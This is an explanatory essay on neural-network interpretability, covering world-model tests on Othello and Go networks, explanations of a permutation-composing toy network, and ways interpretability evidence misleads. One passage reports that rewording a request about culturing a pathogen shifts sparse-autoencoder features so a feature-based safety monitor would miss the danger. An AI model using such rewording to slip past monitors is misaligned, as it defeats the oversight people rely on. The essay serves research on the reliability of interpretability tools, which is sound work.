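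- **Distinction.** Take two sequences that lead to different boards. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's continuations that are real. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces.

They applied the test to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, and to transformers that they had trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One of the Manhattan networks learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets:

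| Network | Top prediction legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

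(The legality and probe figures for Othello come from Li and colleagues.)

A linear probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes, but the network rarely allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same place. It gave valid directions for 99% of trips, but this fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%.

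For Othello, the behavioural evidence agrees with the internal evidence much better than the paper's general conclusion suggests. The synthetic network, which Nanda and colleagues studied, passed the behavioural tests almost perfectly. It also kept producing legal games when up to half of its moves were replaced. The championship network failed the tests, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that probes recovered a less accurate board from it.

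The compression test may be too strict for the championship network, which learned to predict what strong players do. Players who reach the same board by different routes may have different styles, so a good predictor could reasonably use the route. The substitution test is harder to dismiss, because it only checks whether moves are legal. All the championship network's games were legal when it chose every move itself, but only 66% were legal when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves. A 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one replacement, so the network later made an illegal move in most of the games that had a replacement.

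Internal evidence could help explain these failures by distinguishing two cases that the behavioural test can't. If the network gives different outputs after two move sequences that lead to the same board, a researcher could decode the board after each sequence. If the decoded boards differed, that would suggest the network had represented some discs incorrectly. If they matched, the move sequence was probably affecting the output in some other way.

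### Learning new tasks

A later test asks whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call it an inductive bias probe, although it reads no activations. (Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another.) For Othello, the test works like this:

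1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to the same board share a label.
2. Train a copy of the network further on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record which labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. The researchers scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They used openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders, so a network could not score well just by detecting which moves had occurred.

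They trained their own networks on 20 million games and compared them with untrained networks of the same design:

| Design | Same board, same label: Othello-trained | Same board, same label: untrained | Different boards, different labels: Othello-trained | Different boards, different labels: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.632 | 0.228 | 0.797 | 0.990 |
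| Mamba (a newer sequential design) | 0.682 | 0.303 | 0.728 | 0.929 |

Learning Othello made the recurrent network and Mamba, but not the transformer, more consistent about sequences that lead to the same board. It made all three worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that this was partly because their networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. It seemed to recover only as much of the board as it needed for the original task.

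They found a similar problem in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. The formulas were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

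The untrained transformer scored as well as or better than the trained one on the Othello tests, so a high score does not show that a network already represents the board. A low score for telling boards apart does not show that the representation is missing. Even a network that represents every square perfectly may give similar boards the same label after training on random labels, because it generalises from the squares they share. Inconsistent labels for identical boards are better evidence of a problem, since a network that relied only on the board would score 1 for consistency. But a network that represents the board perfectly may also carry information about the order of moves, and further training on 100 examples could make it rely on that instead.

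Vafa and colleagues' networks also differ from Othello-GPT, the network Li and colleagues studied. Vafa and colleagues say in one place that each network's top prediction was legal about 90% of the time, and in another that it was legal nearly 100% of the time. If the lower figure is right, these networks predicted legal moves much less reliably than Othello-GPT and may have represented the board less accurately. Their results therefore don't show how Othello-GPT would do on the test.

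### What "has a world model" can mean

The phrase "has a world model" can stand for any of these claims about an Othello network:

1. A probe can decode the board from its activations.
2. It uses that board to choose moves.
3. It treats all sequences that lead to the same board alike.
4. It computes the board by a general method rather than by many local rules.
5. It relies on the board when it learns a new task.

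The evidence supports the first three for the synthetic Othello-GPT, apart from occasional errors, and counts somewhat against the fourth. The negative results about new tasks come from other networks, so the findings don't contradict each other. Even if Othello-GPT failed the test on new tasks, there wouldn't necessarily be a contradiction. The editing experiments show how the network uses the board to predict legal moves while its weights are fixed. The learning test changes those weights, so its result also depends on which changes are easiest to make with the training procedure.

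The third and fourth claims are easy to confuse. If a network had enough local rules, they could correct one another's mistakes and give the right answer for every sequence. The network would then pass the compression test without having a general method. But a network with a general method would fail the test if it applied that method to a board with a few wrong squares.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a philosophical account of understanding that allows for mixed results like these. On this account, a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect that model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees. A system that only memorises has none, and a system has more if its model is compact and works in a wide range of conditions.

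He argues that deep learning systems often meet these conditions but that their understanding is "fractured". Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the target, and their competence is spread over many fragments that each work locally. Othello-GPT's local rules are a good example of this fragmented competence. But its code for "mine" and "theirs" is a poor example of mismatched variables, because it seemed unnatural only until researchers stopped describing the board in terms of black and white pieces.

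The most useful feature of this account for Othello is that understanding always concerns a particular property. A network could understand which moves are legal without understanding which player has more discs. It would then not distinguish boards that differ only in ways that don't affect legality, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found when their networks reconstructed the board. Degrees of understanding are less informative. A network with a compact method but an unreliable representation of the board might understand legal moves to the same degree as one with a reliable representation and hundreds of local rules, but they would make different mistakes. The first could go wrong in any game where it misrepresents a disc, and the second mainly in positions its rules don't cover.

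## What inspection of Go networks has shown

Researchers have studied the insides of Go networks much less than those of Othello-GPT. The most detailed results on Go networks concern ladders. Ladders and rings can both stretch across the whole board, and Go networks often misjudge them.

### How Leela Zero detects a ladder breaker

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied Leela Zero instead of the stronger engine KataGo because KataGo's input includes a map of the ladders, so its network doesn't have to compute them. Leela Zero's network receives only the stones on the current board and the seven previous boards, plus whose turn it is. Its largest version has 40 layers of two convolutions each, with 256 channels. Du examined the network alone, without the tree search.

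A ladder normally ends when the attacker captures the chased group at the edge of the board. It fails if the chased player already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in the ladder's path. Continuing the chase is then a serious mistake, because the group escapes and leaves the attacker's stones badly exposed.

Du made pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a breaker, and recorded the log probability the policy output gave to the move that continues the ladder. Across 50 pairs, this log probability averaged −0.925 without a breaker (equivalent to a probability of 39.7%) and −3.375 with one (3.4%). The output therefore depends on the breaker, which a black-box experiment could also have shown.

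To find where the network holds this information, Du ran it on boards without a breaker and patched in activations from the matching boards with one. On the usual scale, 0% leaves the log probability at −0.925 and 100% lowers it to −3.375. Patching a single channel, number 118, in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a log probability of

−0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) ≈ −2.88

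The patch lowered the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although there was no breaker on the board. It changed only 1,805 (5 layers × 361 points) of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 layers produce. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower the probability only to about 27%.

The network also detects the breaker about as early as it can. Each layer can carry information at most two points in any direction. In one of Du's examples, the breaker is too far from the ladder to affect the activations there before layer 4, and channel 118 already differed greatly between the two boards by that layer.

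These results are strong evidence that later layers use the information in channel 118, but weaker evidence about what the channel represents. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy output changed completely but channel 118 stayed almost the same, even though it looks like a ladder detector in pictures of its activations. The channel may respond to something much simpler, such as a defending stone in a certain diagonal direction, which later layers combine with other signs of a ladder.

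The patching experiment could not have shown that the channel ignores whether a ladder is present, because every board in the data contained one. It would be easy to make the same mistake with rings, since a channel whose activation differs between closed and open rings might represent neither rings nor liberties.

Much of the mechanism remained unexplained:

- **How channel 118 gets its values.** Du traced its inputs to 154 combinations of layer and channel, involving 89 different channels. Together they reproduced only 31.5% of the difference between boards with and without a breaker, about two-fifths of the effect of patching channel 118 itself.
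- **How later layers use it.** After the first five layers, the information spreads out. When Du patched each channel in turn at every layer, 104 of the 256 had an effect below 1%, which leaves 152 that mattered more.
- **How the network recognises a ladder in the first place.** Du's experiments take the ladder as given and ask only about the breaker.

The findings also cover only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left and have one of two starting lengths. Du chose those lengths because the network performed much worse on shorter and longer ladders. Convolutions don't automatically recognise a rotated pattern, so the network has to learn each direction separately. Two participants in a training programme at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Du did the study, found what appear to be similar early channels for the other three directions.

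This is good evidence that the network represents breakers and uses that information to choose its moves. It shows where the network holds the information but not what algorithm produces it, so we could not write a program that detects breakers in the same way.

### A prediction from the weights

Du also used Leela Zero's weights to make a successful prediction about its behaviour. The network's policy output has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The network can store information about a move at the point where the stone would go, but a pass doesn't correspond to any point on the board.

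The last part of the network turns the 256 channels into two maps of the board and calculates the policy output from them. Du read the weights and found that one map is shifted down by a row. This leaves its top row free, and the network calculates the score for passing mostly from that row. The other map contributes a little to the score, and its third row from the bottom counts more than its other rows.

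This looks like an accident of training. Because the second map resembles the network's move probabilities, the network should be more likely to pass when the most likely moves are in the third row from the bottom. Du constructed an artificial position like this and compared it with three other versions that are equivalent by symmetry. A Go player would treat all four alike, and the network gave nearly the same probabilities to ordinary moves. But its probability of passing was two to three times higher in the version where Du had predicted an increase.

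Someone could have found this quirk without opening the network, by turning boards around and comparing the outputs, but they would have had little reason to look at passing or to put the moves in that row. Du used the weights to choose the experiment and predict its result. The prediction is minor and concerns an artificial board, but it could easily have failed, so its success makes Du's account of the pass calculation much more credible than the weights alone would.

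### Territory and the vocabulary of Go players

Before KataGo, David Wu made pictures of the activations in a smaller Go network. He trained it only to predict the next move in human games, without giving it the winner or the score. Some of its activations still looked like a map of which player would end up owning each part of the board. As a Go player, Wu found the pattern very recognisable. He thought this might help explain why AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that Leela Zero copies, improved so much by using one network for both moves and evaluation. A network that learns to predict moves may already compute much of what it needs to predict the winner.

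The pictures are suggestive but weaker evidence than Du's patching. Wu judged the resemblance by eye, and a map of territory would look similar to a map of where each player has more stones nearby. He also didn't change the activations to see whether the predicted moves changed.

Another of Wu's early experiments shows how hard it is to infer what a network does from its design. He built a component that could carry information along diagonals, so that a network could follow ladders beyond the reach of its convolutions. The component helped a great deal when he trained the network to identify ladders. When he trained it to predict human moves, it still didn't learn to handle ladders, but its predictions improved slightly, so it was using the component for something Wu couldn't identify. He suspected that human games contain too little information about ladders, because good players rarely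 start one that fails. Since a network can fail to learn something it could easily compute, the experiment is also a reason for caution about Wu's later argument that a relay of liberty counts would be easy to learn.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked for human concepts more systematically. They collected 9,524 full-size games with about 458,000 comments by volunteer reviewers. They then trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a certain word, using 30 Go terms and 60 control words. They probed two networks, one trained to imitate human games and the other ELF OpenGo.

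They scored each probe by how often it would rank a position whose comment contained the word above one whose comment didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1:

| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | An attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| fuseki | The opening of the game | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | A repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
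| atari | A threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | An enclosed empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| opponents | Control word | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The Go terms were generally easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy. The two trained networks had very similar scores, although they had learned in different ways. But the probes may not have relied on the concepts themselves. A probe can predict "fuseki" just by detecting that the board has few stones, which would also help it predict "pincer". The high score for "opponents" shows that a word can be predictable without naming any pattern on the board.

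Comments are also noisy labels. A reviewer may discuss a ladder that never happened, and usually won't mention an eye that both players can see. Tomlin and colleagues therefore also wrote rules that detected cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, and did best in early layers, while probes for words in the comments did best in later layers. They suggest that the later layers encode more abstract concepts like those in the comments, but don't claim that either network uses those concepts.

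ELF OpenGo is among the engines that Wu found misjudge rings. The probe results make it unlikely that the engine fails to detect eyes, since they are easy to decode from early in the network. But detecting an eye requires only the points around it. To judge whether a ring is safe, the network has to work out how many eyes belong to the same group, and these probes didn't test for that.

### Inside KataGo on ring positions

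The most detailed published look inside a network at the ring error appears to be in an appendix to the original paper on the attack. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on four pairs of boards. In each pair, they changed the position as little as possible, by moving a stone or by swapping the colour of one or two:

| Source of the position | Effect of the change | True state of the ring | Two channels in layer 26 |
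|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | Opens the ring | Dead | Large difference |
| A game against a person | Opens the ring | Dead | Large difference |
| Based on a game against the adversary | Leaves the ring incomplete | Alive | Clear but smaller difference |
| The same game, with the ring already broken | None that matters | Already broken | No unusual difference |

The same two channels stood out in all three comparisons that involved a closed ring. They differed across the entire board, not just near the changed stones. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

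Wang and colleagues also compared nine versions of KataGo, saved at different times in its training. The two newest had trained on some ring positions. Up to about layer 11, the newest version's activations on a board with a ring were close to those of the version that the adversary attacked. They gradually moved apart after that, most clearly from layer 21 or 22. The same two channels differed most in layer 26. The researchers inferred that KataGo's mistake arises in its later layers. They added that the channels in layer 26 "may not be the root cause of the problem", because the versions already differed in earlier layers.

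That caution is justified, because the two channels may simply carry the network's estimate of who is winning, which would make them much less interesting. Opening a doomed ring changes this estimate a lot, so it would also change the channels a lot. Opening a safe ring should affect both less, and the change in the last pair shouldn't affect either. The estimate concerns the whole board, which would explain why the channels differ everywhere. Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is, which is what we would expect if the channels recorded whether the player to move is ahead.

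If this is right, the channels reflect the result of the error and not its cause. A fifth pair of boards, with no ring but with a single stone that decides the game, could test this. If the two channels differed just as much on these boards, they would have no special connection to rings.

Comparing the versions can't locate the cause either, because further training might leave a wrong count in place and teach later layers to ignore it in familiar positions. The newest version is also a poor example of a repaired network, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* shows that KataGo networks with more ring training still lost to new ring attacks.

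These comparisons used no probes or patching, so they can't test whether KataGo counts anything twice. Other work has not gone much further. Ju and colleagues measured how accurately two networks judged rings, but not how they arrived at their judgements. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Du mentions a group from the same Redwood programme that made little progress on liberty counting. Before building its transformer engine, the FAR.AI team said it planned to study the failure inside the network.

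### A direct test of double counting

A direct test of Wu's relay could start with eyes, as he advised, partly because a network would rarely need to count more than two. A probe would only have to distinguish between no eyes, one eye, and two or more.

The effect of a wrong count should also be clearer for eyes than for liberties, because a network that mistakenly counts a second eye should treat the group as safe. It is hard to say what should happen if the network counts forty liberties where there are ten. Few training games would contain such a number, so different networks might respond differently.

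Leela Zero would be a good network to test. It misjudges rings, it receives no liberty counts as input, and Du found that information about a point on the board mostly stays at that point from layer to layer. The test could go like this:

1. Collect ordinary groups that don't form large loops and have no eyes, one eye or two.
2. At each layer, train probes to read the number of eyes from the activations at a single stone. Train others to read how many eyes lie in each direction along the group, since these are the partial counts that a relay would pass on.
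3. Without further training, use the probes on rings that have one eye, and on matching rings with a break in them.
4. Wherever the probes read two eyes on a closed ring, change the activations so that they read one, and see whether the value output improves.

The ordinary groups matter because the correct count and Wu's faulty one agree on them. A probe trained on rings labelled "one eye" might correct the network's mistake instead of revealing it. Some of the ordinary groups should also be very long, because a wrong reading on a ring might otherwise be due to its length. Players have found positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left.

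#### How the count should grow

Suppose a ring has 40 stones and one eye, and the relay moves two stones per layer, which is about as fast as the convolutions allow. Take a stone that is 10 steps from the eye in one direction and 30 in the other. News of the eye arrives one way at layer 5 and the other way at layer 15. If the messages keep going, they come round again at layers 25 and 35. If somebody cuts the ring on the longer side, only the message from the shorter side arrives:

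| Layer | Count on the closed ring | Count on the broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 3 | 1 |
| 35 | 4 | 1 |

A real relay could be slower, and the count might stop at two because higher numbers make no difference to a group's safety. The order in which the stones reach two is therefore a better test than the exact layers. Both messages travel 20 steps to reach the side of the ring opposite the eye, so the double count should appear there first, at about layer 10. It should then spread in both directions and reach the stone beside the eye last, at about layer 20. If the experimenter moves the eye elsewhere on the ring, the starting point should move too. Few other explanations would predict this pattern. For instance, a tendency to treat any large ring as safe would not explain why the error appears first at the point farthest from the eye.

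#### Correcting the count

If the probes do decode two eyes, the experimenter still has to show that the wrong count causes the wrong evaluation. She would change the activations at the ring's stones along the direction that the probes use, and probably repeat this at every later layer, because the activations at neighbouring stones would keep passing on the old count. The value output should then rate a surrounded ring with one eye as lost, as it does the broken ring.

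She would also need controls. Random changes of the same size should have much less effect. In an ordinary surrounded group with two eyes, changing the count to one should lower the value output about as much as actually removing an eye. In a broken ring with one eye, changing the count to two should reproduce the original mistake, making the network treat a doomed group as safe.

The possible results would have quite different implications:

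| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The probes can't count eyes even in ordinary groups | Nothing about rings. The network may use a vaguer measure of safety, or one that linear probes can't read. |
| They read one eye on closed and broken rings alike | The count is right, so the fault is in another quantity, such as liberties, or in how later layers use the count. |
| They read two eyes on closed rings, but the reading doesn't spread from the side opposite the eye | The network misjudges eyes on rings, but probably not through a relay. |
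| The reading spreads as predicted, but correcting it doesn't improve the value output | The network may contain a relay, but there is no evidence that it causes the error. |
| The reading spreads as predicted, and correcting it improves the value output | Wu's explanation is right in outline, at least for eyes and for this network. |

If the count of eyes were right, the next step would be to repeat the test with liberties. A failure there would be harder to interpret, because the network may track fighting liberties instead of literal ones.

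Researchers could reuse the contrasting examples that Wu spent hours making by hand when he added ring positions to KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues report that these included the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes. Researchers would have to use a version of KataGo from before that training, or another engine, because later versions may have learned these particular positions.

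Researchers could also use the same probes on the transformer engine. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this engine loses to rings too, although its design doesn't force information to travel gradually around a ring. If the double count still appeared opposite the eye and spread from there, the two kinds of network would probably have learned the same faulty method.

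## How explanations built from internal data can fail

Recording a network's activations produces numbers that someone must then interpret. That interpretation can be a guess, and it can be wrong even when the recording is accurate. For example, Leela Zero's channel 118 looked like a ladder detector but wasn't one.

### Three explanations of one small network

Between 2023 and 2025, three research groups studied the same small network design on the same task, and each published a different account of how it works. The task is to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects into one. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves the object in place 1 to place 3. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine. The network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and learns to combine essentially all of the pairs correctly.

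The permutations are an example of a group, a set whose members combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians can assign a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each member of a group so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining the two members. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses such matrices:

1. It looks up a matrix for each of the two permutations.
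2. It multiplies the matrices.
3. It compares the product with the matrix for each of the 120 possible answers and gives the highest score to the best match.

For the 4 by 4 matrices they found in their main network, the score equals the number of objects that the two permutations send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, an answer that swaps two objects scores 2, and one that misplaces every object scores −1.

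Their evidence looked strong. This pattern, together with a simpler one for whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps, explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. They recovered the product matrix from the hidden units almost exactly. Removing the directions that held this matrix raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the other directions did not raise the loss.

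Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They looked at the two numbers that each hidden unit adds together, one from each permutation, and noticed that these took only a few different values. In one of their examples, the numbers depend on where a single object goes:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
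| Number added if the first permutation moves the object in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added if the second permutation moves the object in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only when they come from the same column, that is, when the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first permutation moves that object to place 4, and the second moves the object in place 2 to place 1. The sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the unit switches on. Whenever it is on, the network can exclude every answer that moves the object in place 5 to place 1. A negative sum leaves the unit off, but a second unit with the opposite signs switches on in those cases. With such units for all 25 combinations of starting and final place, the network can exclude every answer but one.

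A set of permutations that share a property of this kind is called a coset. In 228 networks, more than 99% of the hidden units followed cosets to some degree, and most did so almost perfectly. The coset method needs no matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks used any, except in the trivial case of odd and even permutations.

They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their account just as well. A network that rules out answers place by place gives higher scores to answers that share more places with the right one. The matrix account predicts the same pattern, because its score is the number of shared places minus one. Removing the directions that appear to hold the product matrix would damage either kind of network. Chughtai and colleagues had found a real pattern, but it did not show that the network multiplies matrices.

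The third account combines the other two. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found that the matrices act on a small set of vectors, which we can picture as five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. Each permutation's matrix shuffles the arrows just as the permutation shuffles the objects. Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of arrows, and a complete set has one unit for each of the 25 pairs.

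On this account, both earlier groups described individual units correctly but did not work out how the units combine. The account also explains why networks learn one set of 4 by 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common set needs only five arrows and therefore 25 units, while the rarer one needs at least ten arrows and 100 units.

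*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later supported part of the first account by proving that, under idealised training, each unit settles on a single basic type of matrix. The proof replaces the ReLU with squaring, which is easier to analyse.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

To check their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a guarantee about the network's accuracy. The idea comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tried it on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A computer program does the following:

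1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each question, it calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce this lead.
4. It counts the question as proven if the lead is larger than that limit.

Suppose the idealised network's lead is 5. If the difference between the networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must answer correctly. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the question stays unproven, even if the real network is right. The share of proven questions is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy, even when the explanation is false, because any mismatch between the two networks makes correct answers harder to prove.

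Researchers could also get a perfect guarantee by trying all 14,400 questions, without understanding the network. A good explanation should therefore also make the proof faster. The arrow account does, because it implies that the idealised network has the same lead on every question, so the program calculates the lead only once. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question.

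Wu and colleagues ran the test on 100 networks. Using the arrow account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but the guaranteed minimum was close to 0% for about half. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum of 0% for every network, and they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

The researchers examined the networks with poor guarantees and found that many did not fit the arrow account. Some lacked units for certain pairs of arrows, and others used the arrows inconsistently. Yet all 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier groups had described. Without the proofs, one could easily have concluded that the arrow account explained all of them.

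A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for it. The coset explanation doesn't specify exactly which numbers the units use, so the proof has to assume the worst case, and Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high guarantee shows that an explanation is accurate enough to account for the network's answers, but a different explanation might account for them equally well.

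The method is also far from usable on large networks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. *Compact Proofs* also reports that small unexplained errors compound as they pass through the calculation.

### Labels based on a few examples

Researchers usually explain a unit in a language model by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and labeling it with something those inputs have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this procedure with sentences from several text collections and found that the same unit could seem to represent a different concept in each. The labels can mislead because the strongest examples are a tiny share of a unit's inputs, and examples from one collection may share a topic or style that has little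 to do with the unit.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL. If a label is right, the unit should be active on inputs that fit it and inactive on others, and changing the unit should affect the model's use of the labelled concept. Even the labels GPT-4 had rated most highly were often wrong about when the units were active, and changing the units had little or none of the predicted effect.

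These failures occur partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, and label the features instead of the units. But another autoencoder may find different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features matched (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025).

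Rephrasing a sentence can also change its features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example about culturing a pathogen. Replacing a word with a synonym made the strongest features refer to workplace culture instead, so a safety monitor that relied on the feature labels would have missed the danger.

They measured this by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If the lists share ten features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average overlap across layers for sparse autoencoders on five models:

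| Model | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures come from attempts to disrupt the features, so ordinary rephrasing may change them less. They also don't show whether the autoencoder or the model causes the changes. The one-word replacements changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time. If a model processes two versions of a sentence differently, an accurate description of its activations should change too.

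Ladner and Althoff calculated a limit on how far an autoencoder's version of the activations could differ from the real ones. The limit holds for a whole region of activations around a sentence, not just for the examples they tried. Training an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to keep this limit low reduced it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2's own instability, which is plausible, but more features might survive in practice than they could prove.

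Another approach uses a language model to describe activations in words. Barez and colleagues discuss LatentQA, which trains a model for this task. A fluent description can come from the describing model's own knowledge, just as a powerful probe can compute the answer itself. Millicent Li and colleagues found signs of this in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). Such methods could succeed on common tests without access to the other model's activations, and in controlled experiments the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew. A fair test would therefore give another copy of the describing model only the original text and measure how much adding the activations improves on its answers.

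### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Changing a network's activations can also lend false support to an explanation. Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by intervening on 128 networks:

| Change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the stored values for the first and second permutations | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets of values | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% |
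| Replace each ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a much lower loss |

All these results fit the coset account. Stander and colleagues considered the last one especially good evidence, because it is odd and the matrix account doesn't predict it.

Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the networks can't be using the coset method. Yet the results followed the same pattern. Swapping the stored values will break any network that stores its two inputs differently. The effect of the absolute value has a general explanation too:

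ReLU(x) = (x + |x|) / 2

If the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its units, only |x|/2 affects the answer. Using |x| instead doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their success did little to support it. A good way to discover that a successful intervention is weak evidence is to run it on a network for which the account can't be true.

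Patching a single direction can also mislead by switching on a normally inactive part of the network, as in the earlier example with two units. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* reports the same effect in real language models, both when they recall facts and when they complete sentences about Mary and John.

GPT-2 small has many directions that could cause such accidents. In each layer, 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the units' activations have no effect on anything that follows. An automatic search for a direction that changes the answer can combine one of these with a direction that affects the output but normally stays constant. Researchers can check for this by removing the part of the direction that has no effect and patching again. In the two-unit example, this leaves only the second unit, which has the same value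 for both inputs, so the patch no longer changes anything.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disagreed with this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov et al.'s technical definition of an illusion, so the check may reject good explanations. They also argued that the illusions in real models came from the way Makelov et al. had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply gives a reason not to treat the check as decisive, but a successful patch still doesn't establish that the network uses the patched representation, since the two-unit network remains a clear counterexample. Makelov et al. also accept that patching a direction can work well, and give a successful case in which earlier analysis of the network had already shown where to look.

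### When several explanations pass the same tests

Better tests can rule out bad explanations and still leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits, or parts of a network, that each reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from possible algorithms instead, more than one passed causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different sets of directions.

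A made-up network shows how two circuits can both pass. It has to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and it has four hidden units:

- A is 1 if at least one input is on.
- B is 1 if both inputs are on.
- C is 1 if only the left input is on.
- D is 1 if only the right input is on.

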